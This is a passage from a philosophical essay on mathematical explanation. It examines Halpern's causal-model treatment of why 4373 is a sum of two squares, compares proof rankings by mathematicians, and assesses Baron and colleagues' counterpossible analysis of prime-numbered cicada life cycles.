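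M₂ wrongly makes S equal to 1 when P and R are both 0. Since 4373 is odd, if it did not leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, it would leave remainder 3, and then it could not be a sum of two squares. An agent who knows this can replace the equation in M₂ with S = R. The pair still explains S = 1, and neither conjunct does so alone.

### How the explanation changes with the agent

The same clauses give other results for agents who know more or less. All the agents in this table know Fermat's theorem, and the table leaves out the trivial explanation of S = 1 by itself:

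| The agent's state | Explanation of S = 1 | Nontrivial? |
|---|---|---|
| knows R = 1, unsure about P and about the model | P = 1 and R = 1 | yes |
| unsure about P, R and the model | P = 1 and R = 1 | yes |
| knows R = 1 and accepts M₁, unsure about P | P = 1 | no |
| knows P = 1, unsure about R and about the model | R = 1 | no |
| knows P = 1 and R = 1, unsure about the model | R = 1 | no |

An agent who accepts M₁ is like the wet-forest investigator who knows about the lightning. Once told that 4373 is a sum of two squares, this agent can infer that it is prime. The explanation in the first row is nontrivial only because the agent thinks that 4373 might be composite and still be a sum of two squares.

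An agent who accepts only M₂, with Halpern's equation, gets the stranger result that "4373 is composite" is a nontrivial explanation of why 4373 is a sum of two squares. Setting P to 0 makes S equal to 1 in both of the agent's settings, P = 0 is part of a cause in the composite setting, and S is also 1 in the prime setting. The definition allows this because no clause requires an explanation to be true. Halpern and Pearl noticed this omission in their own definition and suggested specifying the actual context and requiring the explanation to hold there. This requirement seems necessary for mathematics, since an agent's impossible settings can never be actual.

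Someone who has never heard of Fermat's theorem considers settings possible in which P and R are 1 and S is 0, so "P = 1 and R = 1" fails EX1(b) for that person. In such cases, Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include part of the causal model. If a person knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos but not that asbestos causes cancer, the explanation of his illness is that asbestos causes cancer. Likewise, for someone who knows that 4373 is a prime with remainder 1, the explanation would be the theorem.

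Ignorance of a fact and ignorance of an equation are not deeply different here. Halpern and Pass point out that a modeller can always move uncertainty about the model into the context by adding an outside variable whose value determines the equations. The four settings for 4373 then become four contexts of a single model.

### Facts the agent already knows

According to Halpern, an explanation leaves out what the agent already knows unless it is needed to satisfy EX1(a). The wet-forest investigator already knows about the lightning, so the explanation omits it. The agent in the first row of the table knows that R = 1, but the explanation includes it because P = 1 is not a cause in M₂.

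According to McAreavey and Liu, the philosopher Jan Borner objects that the definition is inconsistent because it sometimes drops a conjunct on the grounds that the agent already believes it or could deduce it, but sometimes keeps one that the agent could deduce just as easily. In one of Borner's cases, a forest burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where there is spilled benzine. The agent knows that lightning struck and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine. The definition then counts "someone dropped a match" as an explanation, without the benzine that the match would have needed. Borner complains that this assumes logical omniscience and would "confront human agents with riddles".

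Halpern's agent may not know arithmetic, but the definition still treats the agent as able to see everything that follows from the settings in K. This is awkward for an account meant to avoid assuming omniscience. The assumption does little harm with only four settings, but it would matter in a model with a variable for every step of a long proof.

Borner's amended definition lets an explanation omit part of a sufficient cause only if the agent is certain of that part. Applied to the four settings, it accepts both "P = 1 and R = 1" and the shorter "P = 1". That seems closer to how people talk, since one would probably just say "because it's prime" to someone who can see that the number ends in 73.

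Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, go further and would remove such requirements from the definition. They start from Halpern and Pearl's original version but drop its demands that an explanation be minimal and new to the listener. On their view, explanations have these features because speakers in ordinary conversation take account of what the listener knows. They take "φ because X = x" to mean that X = x is an actual cause of φ, so a listener who accepts the statement rules out every setting where X = x is not an actual cause of φ. For our agent, "because it's prime" would leave only the prime setting of M₁. The agent would then have learned that a composite 4373 would not have been a sum of two squares, which the speaker has no grounds to claim. Halpern's longer explanation does not have this consequence, which is a reason to keep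 R = 1 in it.

### Whether proofs give causal explanations

Many philosophers would accept all these calculations but deny that they have anything to do with causes. Halpern replies that he sees no real conceptual difference between explaining why 4373 is a sum of two squares by its remainder and explaining a child's poor school results by a year of remote learning during the COVID pandemic. He also points out that people say "the reason that the theorem is true is because" and then give a proof, which suggests to him that they think of proofs as causal explanations. He grants that the mathematical facts are "not themselves causal". *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern 2024) had presented the same definition and the same four settings without this defence.

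The argument from "because" is weak. People also use the word to give a reason for believing something, as in "it must have rained, because the street is wet", where the wet street did not cause the rain. Someone who says "because" before a proof may also be giving a reason for belief. Harding and colleagues assume only that the word communicates dependence, which is typically causal. Using equations and interventions does not show that an explanation is causal either. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017) uses both for explanations of physical facts by mathematical ones, and it calls these explanations non-causal. Much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* also covers debates about non-causal explanation.

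Halpern's result does not depend on how this argument is settled. The check of EX1 to EX4 used only the equations and the effects of replacing them with fixed values. A reader who dislikes the word "cause" can say that S depends on R without changing any step. The result does require the dependence to run from R to S. This direction is an assumption of the model, and no argument is given for it.

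### What the modeller has to decide

Halpern aims to show that explanations of mathematical statements are a special case of a general theory. The philosopher Christopher Pincock holds that an explanation is genuinely mathematical only if mathematics appears in it in some special way. Halpern suspects that his own account would not meet this requirement, and he is not sure that there is a distinction between genuinely mathematical explanations and others.

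Halpern also leaves the choice of impossible settings to the modeller. The settings must represent the agent accurately, and a poor choice would produce "explanations" that are no use to the person who asked. Baron and his colleagues focus on what else would be true in such a setting. Halpern largely avoids this question by using so few variables that the divisors of a composite 4373 never come up.

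This is reasonable if the aim is to describe what a particular person would find explanatory, since people who ask about 4373 rarely have a view about its imaginary factors. But Halpern included M₂ only because he judged that a typical agent would consider it possible, and without it the explanation would be P = 1, which is trivial. A critic may well object that this makes mathematical explanation too subjective.

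The choice of variables matters as much, because a statement cannot explain anything in a model that cannot express it. Halpern treats the variables as the concepts salient to the agent, and he relies on this to answer Marc Lange's objection that accounts of this kind allow too many explanations of the same fact. Halpern and Pearl had already observed that adding a variable can create an explanation where there was none. Their examples are the gods that people introduced to account for otherwise inexplicable events and the names that doctors give to clusters of symptoms. The model of 4373 used here has no variable for the equation 4373 = 62² + 23², so the direct calculation cannot yet serve as an alternative to Fermat's theorem as an explanation.

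## Comparing two explanations of the same mathematical fact

One explanation of why 4373 is a sum of two squares (S = 1) is that it is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 (P = 1 and R = 1). Another is that it equals 62² + 23² (D = 1). Halpern uses two measures of explanation quality to argue that the first is better. Both measures depend on the probabilities in the agent's epistemic state.

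### Partial explanations and the two measures

One of the measures was originally meant for answers that are good but incomplete. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Gärdenfors, someone wonders why Victoria has a tan and learns that she took a holiday in the Canary Islands. The holiday may not be the cause, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have gone to a tanning salon. If the listener assigns a probability of 0.9 to sunny weather, given that Victoria went there and has a tan, then the holiday is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. The complete explanation is that she went there and it was sunny.

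For a candidate explanation X = x of a fact φ, Halpern's two measures are:

- The probability of X = x given φ.
- The probability that EX1 holds. This consists of two numbers: the probability that the causal condition EX1(a) is met, given that X = x and φ both hold, and the probability that the sufficiency condition EX1(b) is met.

A full explanation scores 1 on both parts of the second measure, and a partial explanation scores less than 1 on at least one of them.

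### Adding the calculation to the model

To compare the two answers, Halpern adds D to M₁ and M₂, the models he used for the theorem-based answer. If D is 1, then S is 1 whatever the other variables are. If D is 0, 4373 might still be the sum of two other squares, so the old equations apply: S = min(P, R) in M₁ and S = max(1 − P, R) in M₂. R is still 1 throughout, so two models, two values of P and two values of D make eight settings. The last column lists every minimal cause of S = 1 under the modified definition, apart from S = 1 itself:

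| Model | P | D | S | Minimal causes of S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | none, since S is 0 |
| M₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | R = 1; also P = 1 |
| M₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | D = 1 |
| M₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | D = 1 with R = 1; also D = 1 with P = 1 |
| M₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | P = 0 with R = 1 |
| M₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | R = 1 |
| M₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | D = 1 with P = 0 and R = 1 |
| M₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | D = 1 with R = 1 |

The values agree with arithmetic only in the two rows where P and D are both 1.

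### Whether the calculation is a full explanation

Halpern holds that D = 1 is only a partial explanation. It satisfies EX1(b) everywhere, because setting D to 1 always makes S equal to 1. But he finds that it satisfies EX1(a) in just one setting, the third row of the table, and gives the last row as an example of failure. The theorem-based explanation satisfies both clauses in every setting, so he concludes that it is at least as good whatever the probabilities are.

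The table does not support this. In the last row, setting D to 0 leaves S at 1, because 4373 is still a prime with remainder 1. Setting R to 0 also leaves S at 1, because 4373 still equals 62² + 23². Setting both to 0 makes S equal to 0, as Fermat's theorem requires for an odd prime with remainder 3. So D = 1 and R = 1 together are a minimal cause. The same pair is a minimal cause in M₁ when P and D are both 1.

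In the other two rows with D = 1, 4373 is composite. In M₁, setting D to 0 is enough to make S equal to 0, so D = 1 is a cause by itself. In M₂, a composite number counts as a sum of two squares anyway, so making S equal to 0 requires setting D to 0, P to 1 and R to 0 together. No smaller change works, so D = 1 is part of a minimal cause in M₂ too.

EX1(a) allows added conjuncts, so being part of a cause is enough to satisfy it. Borner (2023) reads the clause the same way in *Causal Explanations*. D = 1 therefore satisfies EX1(a) in all four settings where it holds. It also meets the remaining conditions. No smaller part of it would suffice, and the explanation is nontrivial because S is 1 in three settings where D is 0.

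Halpern also needs this allowance to say that lightning explains the fire in the dry forest. When 4373 is prime and D is 1, the calculation and the remainder are related in the same way as the lightning and the match. Under the two older definitions of cause, D = 1 does not need the allowance, because one may set P and R to values other than their actual ones while testing D.

If we bar added conjuncts, the verdict on D = 1 is correct, but the theorem-based explanation also fails wherever D is 1, because no change to P or R can make S equal to 0 there. Both explanations then fail in exactly the two settings that agree with arithmetic.

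So the second measure does not give the theorem the advantage that Halpern claims. With added conjuncts, both explanations score 1 on both parts. Without them, the score of the theorem-based explanation on EX1(a) is the probability that D is 0 given that P is 1. Oddly, the theorem therefore becomes a worse explanation as the agent grows more confident that 62² + 23² is 4373. The score of D = 1 is the probability that M₁ is right and 4373 is composite, given that D is 1, and it can be higher or lower than the theorem's score.

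The earlier version of Halpern's paper gave the verdict on D = 1 without qualification. The 2025 version adds that the verdict depends on the choice of settings, and that for some agents D = 1 "might well be an explanation". By the check above, D = 1 is an explanation even for the agent he describes as typical.

The definition does distinguish between agents who have done different amounts of work. For someone who has done the sum and is certain of it, D = 1 is a trivial explanation, while "P = 1 and R = 1" is still nontrivial. For someone who has finished the eighteen trial divisions, the theorem-based explanation reduces to R = 1 and is trivial, while D = 1 is nontrivial. In each case the agent learns something new from the answer they have not yet worked through. This seems right, but it does not favour either answer in general.

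### Which explanation is more probable

The first measure compares the probability of P = 1 with the probability of D = 1, both given S = 1. (R is 1 in every setting, so it makes no difference.) S is 1 in every setting where either fact holds, so conditioning on S = 1 divides both probabilities by the same number. The settings where both facts hold count equally for both sides and cancel out. This leaves a comparison between

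Pr(P = 1 and D = 0) and Pr(P = 0 and D = 1).

Halpern argues that the first should usually be larger because there are many primes below a number n, about half of which leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, but at most one number equal to 62² + 23². He puts the number of primes below n at roughly ln(n), which is about 8 for n = 4373. The prime number theorem gives about n/ln(n), or 522, and the exact count is 596. The correction strengthens his argument, since roughly 300 of these primes leave remainder 1.

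Now take an agent who has not done the sum and treats 4373 as a random number with remainder 1. There are 1,094 such numbers up to 4373, so this agent gives P = 1 a probability of about 0.27 and D = 1 a probability of about 0.001. A second agent has done the sum and is 99 per cent sure of it, but has not tested whether 4373 is prime. For simplicity, let both agents treat P, D and the choice of model as independent, and let them consider M₁ and M₂ equally likely. The last two rows give the scores for EX1(a) if we bar added conjuncts:

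| | Has not done the sum | Almost sure of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(P = 1 and D = 0) | 0.270 | 0.003 |
| Pr(P = 0 and D = 1) | 0.001 | 0.723 |
| EX1(a) score, theorem | 0.999 | 0.010 |
| EX1(a) score, calculation | 0.365 | 0.365 |

On both measures, the first agent should prefer the theorem and the second should prefer the calculation. An agent who has also finished the trial divisions gives both facts a probability of nearly 1, so the first measure hardly distinguishes them. Halpern's counting argument therefore applies only to the first agent. Even that agent is a little artificial, because anyone who hears the second answer can see that 62² ends in 4 and 23² ends in 9, so the sum ends in 3 as it should, and can do the whole calculation in under a minute.

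A more general problem is that the first measure is highest for trivial explanations, such as "It is a sum of two squares because it is a sum of two squares." A trivial explanation holds wherever φ does, so its probability given φ is 1. Since Halpern assumes that every setting has a positive probability, no nontrivial explanation can reach 1.

Halpern and Pearl saw a version of this problem with physical causes. If an agent thinks there is a tiny chance that a forest burned without oxygen, the presence of oxygen is a very probable explanation of the fire but a barely informative one. They therefore add a measure of explanatory power, which for a full explanation is the probability that φ would hold given X = x, judged before the agent learns φ. Oxygen scores low because most forests with oxygen are not on fire. But this measure doesn't separate the two answers about 4373 either, because each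 makes S = 1 certain. Halpern and Pearl also say that powerful explanations tend to be less probable, and that they see no obvious way to resolve this tension.

### The polynomial example

Halpern's other example asks why f(2) = 0 for a polynomial of degree 11. The published polynomial has a second x⁹ term where x⁴ should be, which makes f(2) equal to 496. With the correction, it is

f(x) = x¹¹ − 6x¹⁰ + 11x⁹ − 17x⁸ + 22x⁷ − 5x⁶ + 10x⁵ + x⁴ − 2x³ − x + 2.

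One answer is to substitute 2 for x and add up the terms:

2048 − 6144 + 5632 − 4352 + 2816 − 320 + 320 + 16 − 16 − 2 + 2 = 0.

The other answer is that x − 2 is a factor of f:

f(x) = (x − 2)(x¹⁰ − 4x⁹ + 3x⁸ − 11x⁷ − 5x⁵ + x³ − 1).

To confirm this, we can multiply the second bracket by x and then by −2:

- x¹¹ − 4x¹⁰ + 3x⁹ − 11x⁸ − 5x⁶ + x⁴ − x
- −2x¹⁰ + 8x⁹ − 6x⁸ + 22x⁷ + 10x⁵ − 2x³ + 2

The two lines add up to f(x). When x is 2, the first bracket is 0, so the product is 0 and we don't need to calculate the second bracket, which is −1817.

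Halpern thinks the factorisation is the better explanation for many people. He assumes the agent knows that x − 2 is a factor exactly when f(2) = 0, so the factorisation has probability 1 given the explanandum. But the agent may not notice that the long sum is f(2), and so may think the sum could be nonzero even though f(2) = 0. The agent then assigns a lower probability to the sum being 0, which Halpern argues may not be an explanation at all.

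This argument has two problems. The factorisation has probability 1 only because it fails EX4, so it is a trivial explanation by Halpern's definition. A setting where the sum is not 0 also cannot show that the sum fails EX1(a), because EX1(a) concerns only settings where the sum is 0 and f(2) = 0. For the sum to fail EX1(a), the agent would have to think that the sum might be 0 without being part of any cause of f(2) = 0.

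Such an agent is also hard to imagine. By definition, f(2) is what one gets by substituting 2 for x, and someone who doesn't know this is unlikely to know how factors relate to zeros. An agent who knows both facts gives both answers a probability of 1. Halpern is surely right that f(2) = 0 is easier to see from the factorisation than from a sum of eleven terms. But his agents see every consequence of their settings at once, so the model cannot represent one fact as easier to see than another.

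### How mathematicians rank proofs

Halpern believes, but has not proved, that his measures will agree with the judgements of working mathematicians. The most relevant evidence comes from *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which used nine arguments for the claim that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Moving everything to one side gives x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0, whose left side factorises as (x − 1)²(x − 4).

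The judges were 38 research mathematicians, 16 in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers. Each saw twenty pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the claim holds. The instructions told them not to think about how a particular audience would receive it. From the 760 choices, Mejía Ramos and colleagues estimated a score b for each argument, using a model in which judges choose argument i over argument j with probability e^b(i) / (e^b(i) + e^b(j)). The scores were:

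| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Factorises the equation, in short prose | 1.52 |
| States the factorisation in one line | 1.23 |
| Substitutes y + 1 for x | 1.01 |
| Checks 1 and 4, then derives a contradiction from a third solution | 0.78 |
| Shows that no other x satisfies the equation | 0.56 |
| Factorises as in the first row, but with every step in two columns | −0.18 |
| Uses a Taylor series | −0.25 |
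| Turns a cube into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Finds roots very near 1 and 4 by computer | −2.70 |

The mathematicians agreed closely. When the researchers repeatedly split them into two random groups and scored the arguments from each group's judgments, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95. An earlier survey by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein had found little agreement when 112 mathematicians rated a single proof on twenty adjectives, but the adjectives did not include "explanatory".

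The ranking only weakly supports Halpern's view of the polynomial. The top two arguments are factorisations and the bottom one is numerical, which seems to fit that view, but the computer argument only approximates the roots, whereas the long sum proves exactly that f(2) = 0. The fourth argument also did well, even though it begins by checking the solutions directly.

The sixth row is harder for Halpern to explain. It contains the same mathematical argument as the first, but under the fitted model a judge would choose the first over it about 85 per cent of the time. A causal model with variables for the mathematical facts would treat the two as the same explanation and score them equally. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail gets in the way of readers who don't need it. A theory of communication can account for this more easily. In the model of Harding and colleagues,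 for example, a speaker weighs the usefulness of a message against its drawbacks, which may include its length or complexity.

It is also unclear whose epistemic state Halpern's two measures should use. A mathematician who has read and checked two proofs is certain of the facts in both, so both measures rate the proofs equally, yet the mathematicians in the study had clear preferences. Halpern could reply that they were imagining a reader who had not yet seen the proofs. They may have done so despite the instructions, and they would probably have imagined similar readers, since they all know the basic facts about polynomials. Mejía Ramos and colleagues make this point on behalf of any theory that ties explanation to understanding, and expect less agreement about proofs in specialised fields.

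Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, instead treats "more explanatory than" as an objective relation between proofs of the same theorem from the same premises. The more explanatory proof better balances simplicity and depth, where a fact is deep if it reveals a lot about the mathematical structure. For example, typing a row, column or diagonal of a calculator keypad forwards and then backwards gives sixteen six-digit numbers, such as 123321, all divisible by 37. One can prove this by dividing each number by 37, or by noting that the first three digits have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, so that the number is 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. The second proof is shorter and deeper.

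Halpern's approach allows a very different explanation of why 123321 is divisible by 37, namely that 123284 is divisible by 37 and the two numbers differ by 37. He accepts this explanation if the people involved have just been discussing 123284. They would also find it very probable, so his first measure would rank it highly. Wilhelm's account doesn't depend on the conversation, but it doesn't settle which explanation is better for 4373. Fermat's theorem is deeper than the equation 4373 = 62² + 23², but the calculation is much simpler, especially since the proof from the theorem still needs eighteen trial divisions. Wilhelm gives no formula for weighing depth against simplicity.

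The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof lets one see how the result would change if the object were replaced by another of the same kind. This idea, which Mejía Ramos and colleagues describe, seems closer to what people like about the theorem. The next prime after 4373 is 4391, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so by the theorem it is not a sum of two squares. The prime after that, 4397, leaves remainder 1, so it must be a sum of two squares, and it equals 61² + 26². We can't work out either result from the equation for 4373. Neither of Halpern's measures can capture this difference here, because every variable in the model is about 4373.

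## Altering arithmetic and tracing the effect on the world

We can also find out what a property of a number contributes by keeping the number and changing the property. Baron and colleagues hold some facts fixed, change one, and follow the consequences through everything else. In their view, people treat ordinary counterfactuals the same way. To work out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown her rock at a bottle, we might keep the past the same until just before the throw, remove the throw, and see what happens to the bottle. In their mathematical cases, they change a fact about a number and have to trace the consequences to something physical.

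The usual mistake is to hold too much fixed. Suppose John wore a green jacket for a photograph, and someone asks what would have happened if he had worn a blue one. He wouldn't have been wearing the green jacket. Someone who held fixed that he was wearing it would conclude, absurdly, that the green jacket would have been blue, and so green would be blue. Baron and colleagues think people who derive absurdities from "if 13 were composite" make the same mistake. They grant that it may be less clear in arithmetic which facts to stop holding fixed, but they think this only means there are more decisions to make.

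### Why cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years

The main example comes from the philosopher Alan Baker. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years and others every 17. Ecological conditions limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the explanation assumes that the cicadas have predators which also appear periodically. A six-year predator can meet 12-year cicadas every time they emerge, but 13-year cicadas only once in 78 years. The only primes between 12 and 18 are 13 and 17, and a prime shares no factor above 1 with any smaller number. Cicadas with these cycles therefore meet periodic predators as rarely as possible.

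Baron and colleagues want a procedure that gives the right verdicts on four conditionals:

| | Conditional | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CF1 | If 13 also had the factors 2 and 6, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. | true |
| CF2 | If 17 also had the factors 2 and 6, the cicadas would not have 17-year cycles. | true |
| CF3 | If 12 also had the factors 5 and 7, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. | false |
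| CF4 | If 13 also had the factors 19 and 23, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. | false |

They assume that the cicada explanation is good and ask what one would have to hold fixed to get these verdicts, without arguing for the verdicts themselves. The false conditionals matter because, if every change to arithmetic affected the cicadas, we would learn nothing special about 13 from the truth of CF1.

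### One changed product

If 2 × 6 is 13 and everything else stays the same, then 2 × 6 is also 12, which is a contradiction. So Baron and colleagues start with the change, hold some portion of arithmetic fixed, and check for a contradiction. If they find one, they hold less fixed and try again, until they reach the largest amount of mathematics that is consistent with the change. If there are several largest amounts, they choose whichever is of interest in the context.

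For CF1, they replace multiplication with an operation, which we can write as ⊗, that gives the same results except that 2 ⊗ 6 = 13. We can also set 6 ⊗ 2 = 13. Each pair of numbers still has exactly one product, so they conclude that there is no contradiction. They call this a "surgical strike" on 13 that leaves the rest of number theory alone.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that this approach leads to contradictions, sometimes leaves no clear space in which to trace consequences, and adds nothing to the explanation. She derives a contradiction from the altered equation 2 ⊗ 6 = 13. Since 2 ⊗ 3 = 6, one can replace the 6 to get 2 ⊗ 2 ⊗ 3 = 13. But 2 ⊗ 2 = 4 and 4 ⊗ 3 = 12, so 2 ⊗ 2 ⊗ 3 = 12, and therefore 12 = 13. She considers forbidding the substitution of equals, removing 12 from the numbers, and dropping 2 ⊗ 3 = 6 or 2 ⊗ 2 = 4, but finds that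 each gives up too much.

None of them is necessary, because the derivation leaves out the brackets:

- (2 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 = 4 ⊗ 3 = 12
- 2 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) = 2 ⊗ 6 = 13

These are different calculations with different results. We can omit the brackets in ordinary arithmetic because multiplication is associative, so moving them never changes the product. The operation ⊗ is consistent even though it is not associative. Kasirzadeh's claim that the contradictions are unavoidable in classical logic is therefore wrong for this example.

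Baron and colleagues also give up some theorems, since they say that ⊗ preserves the same theorems apart from whatever changing 13's factors disrupts. One of the theorems lost is associativity, a law about all numbers. The number 12 changes too, because 2 and 6 are no longer among its factors. Multiplication also no longer agrees with repeated addition. Six 2s still add up to 12, but multiplying 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 by 2 now gives 8, 10, 13, 14 and 16.

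Kasirzadeh says that ⊗ violates the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. The theorem still holds as she words it, because every such number has exactly one list of prime factors, ignoring order and brackets. But 12 and 13 now have the same list (2, 2 and 3), as do 24 and 26, and every other pair of the form 12k and 13k. A list of primes therefore no longer identifies a number, which is much of what makes the theorem useful. She also asks what would become of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Losing 13 as a prime seems to do little harm to the conjecture, since 16 is 5 + 11 as well as 3 + 13, and 26 is 7 + 19 as well as 13 + 13.

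It is possible to make 2 × 6 equal 13 and keep associativity. To multiply two numbers, first replace any 12 with 13 and any 13 with 12, then multiply as usual, and finally make the same swap in the answer. This gives the following comparison:

| | Ordinary multiplication | One product changed | 12 and 13 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 × 12 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
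| 2 × 13 | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| Is it associative? | yes | no | yes |
| Does a list of primes identify one number? | yes | no | yes |
| Does 2 × 6 equal six 2s added together? | yes | no | no |
| Primes from 12 to 18 | 13, 17 | 17 | 12, 17 |

The instruction to keep as much mathematics as possible does not determine which of the last two columns to use, because changing one product preserves more individual facts while swapping preserves more laws. Baron and colleagues would leave the choice to the context, but the choice affects which cycle is best for the cicadas, since 12 is prime in one arithmetic and composite in the other.

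No choice can keep multiplication as repeated addition while leaving addition unchanged, because 2 × 6 would then be six 2s added together, which is 12. Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, argues that changing 13 in this way changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. That seems right for multiplication, but Baron and colleagues can reply that much stays the same. For example, if 17 were composite, it would still come between 16 and 18 and still be the number of the Star in a tarot deck.

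### Letting the contradiction stand

One could instead keep all of arithmetic, add 2 × 6 = 13, and accept the contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so this would make CF3 and CF4 true along with CF1. Paraconsistent logics don't have this rule. Baron and colleagues mention using such a logic but see no need for it in many cases.

Kasirzadeh objects that a logic that tolerates some contradictions need not tolerate "13 is prime and 13 is not prime." Its defenders have to separate harmless contradictions from absurd ones, and nobody has shown that this one is harmless. She adds that 13 explains anything about cicadas only because it is prime in ordinary arithmetic. If 13 is both prime and not prime, it is unclear what has changed. She grants that mathematicians have used inconsistent mathematics successfully. In the early calculus, they found the rate of change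 of x² by dividing (x + ε)² − x² by ε, which gives 2x + ε, and then dropping the ε. The division requires ε not to be 0, but the last step treats it as 0. On her account, this worked because mathematicians never relied on both assumptions at once.

Her demand for a principled distinction is fair, and logicians can partly meet it. In some inconsistent arithmetics, every ordinary theorem remains true, although some are also false. One merges all the numbers from 12 upwards into a single number, so 12 = 13 is both true and false. Adding 1 to both sides gives 13 = 14, then 14 = 15, and so on. Subtracting is no longer a valid step, so 0 = 1 does not follow.

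A logic that tolerates contradictions keeps this one from spreading, but it is no use in the cicada case. If 12 = 13 and adding 1 still works, every possible cycle from 12 to 18 years has the same length, so natural selection cannot favor a 13-year cicada over a 14-year one. Using such a logic therefore still requires giving up some arithmetic, which Baron and colleagues do more simply by changing the multiplication table.

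### From numbers to years

To trace the effect of the altered arithmetic on the insects, Baron and colleagues use a morphism from numbers to lengths of time in years. A morphism is a map from one structure to another that preserves some of the first structure's relations. If one holds the map fixed while changing the numbers, the years have to change to match. Of the physical facts, Baron and colleagues recommend holding fixed the laws of nature and usually the past up to a certain time.

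Under CF1, a 13-year interval divides into six two-year segments or two six-year segments. Predators with those cycles therefore meet 13-year cicadas, which then evolve some other cycle. CF2 works in the same way. Under CF3, a 12-year interval becomes divisible into segments of five and seven years. This makes 12 an even worse choice, but 13 remains as good a choice as before. Under CF4, a 13-year interval becomes divisible by 19 and 23, but no predators have such long cycles, so the cicadas' cycle doesn't change.

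Natural numbers also represent many physical quantities besides cicada life cycles. If all the maps from numbers to these quantities were held fixed, a change to arithmetic could alter physics so much that cicadas would never exist. For example, if the change turned the inverse-square law of gravity into an inverse-cube law, galaxies would not form, and there would be no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore hold only the map to cicada life cycles fixed and allow the others to fail.

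Even this one map does not clearly give the right result for CF1. Lengths of time add up, and ⊗ does not change addition, so six two-year segments still last 12 years. A two-year predator that appears in year 0 will appear in years 10, 12 and 14, and will miss the cicadas in year 13. The predator appears in year 13 only if the map is based on the multiplication table and not on addition. It then appears in years 10, 13 and 14, with gaps of three years and one year, although its cycle is supposed to be two years.

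The change is also too small. Under ⊗, a six-year predator meets the 13-year cicadas in year 13, but not in years 26, 39, 52 or 65, because 6 is not a factor of those numbers. It next meets them in year 78, as it would under ordinary arithmetic. One extra meeting is hardly enough to make a species evolve a different cycle. If 12 and 13 are swapped, the multiples of 13 are 13, 24, 36 and so on, and the six-year predator meets the cicadas every time. But the 13-year cicadas now emerge after 13 years, then after 11 more, then after 12 more. They behave almost exactly like 12-year cicadas, which suggests that only the labels have changed. CF1 sounds true because we assume that a k-year predator meets the cicadas at every emergence whenever k is a factor of their cycle. Baron and colleagues have to hold that rule fixed, and it does not follow from a map that preserves lengths of time.

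On tracing consequences, Kasirzadeh objects that CF4 is false because of the ecological limit on cycles, not the altered arithmetic. If a 13-year interval could contain a 23-year one, perhaps the limit would also rise to 23 years. The objection about ecology is weak, because every counterfactual relies on background facts. Whether a forest would have burned without lightning depends on whether the wood was dry, but that doesn't disqualify the lightning as a cause. The point about the limit is better, because it is unclear why the map should change divisibility but not the comparison of lengths.

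She also considers "if 13 had only the factor 1, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles". In this case 13 would not be prime, because a prime has two factors, but a 13-year cycle would still avoid all the predators. The conditional is therefore false. In CF4, too, 13 stops being prime without affecting the cicadas' cycle. The cycle depends on whether 13 has a factor from 2 up to the longest predator cycle. So the truth of CF1 does not establish the simpler claim "if 13 were not prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles", unless there is reason to think 13 would have stopped being prime by gaining a small factor.

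Fraser (2026), in *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation*, objects that fixing the map assumes what Baron and colleagues need to show. Fraser gives the example of someone whose shoes and shirt are both red. If we stipulate that they must match, then the shoes would have been blue if the shirt had been blue, but the colour of the shoes still does not depend on the colour of the shirt. Baron and colleagues could fairly answer that, as they say themselves, they only set out what defenders of the cicadas' dependence on arithmetic must hold fixed, and did not try to prove that dependence. The defenders would still have to show that it exists. Fraser also asks why a composite 13 would still be the number 13, if its mathematical properties are what make it that number.

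### Setting a mathematical variable to 0

Baron and colleagues also put the cicadas into a causal model with twenty true-or-false variables. Some are mathematical, some are about animals, and some are mixed. Five of them are enough to see how the model works:

- Predator: there is a predator with a two-year cycle.
- Thirteen: 13 is prime.
- Seventeen: 17 is prime.
- Coprime: 13 and 17 each share no factor above 1 with 2 or with 3.
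- Cycles: the cicadas will evolve cycles of 13 and 17 years.

Each equation sets its variable to the minimum of the variables it depends on, like the one for the wet forest. The equation for Coprime is min(Thirteen, Seventeen, Rule), where Rule is the claim that a prime is coprime with every other number. (This should be every smaller number, since 13 divides 26.) Cycles depends on Coprime, Predator and other facts about the animals.

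Intervening to set Predator to 0 makes Cycles 0. Intervening to set Coprime to 0 also makes Cycles 0, while leaving Thirteen, Seventeen and Rule at 1. Baron and colleagues emphasise how alike the two interventions are, since the calculation is the same whether the variable is about insects or numbers.

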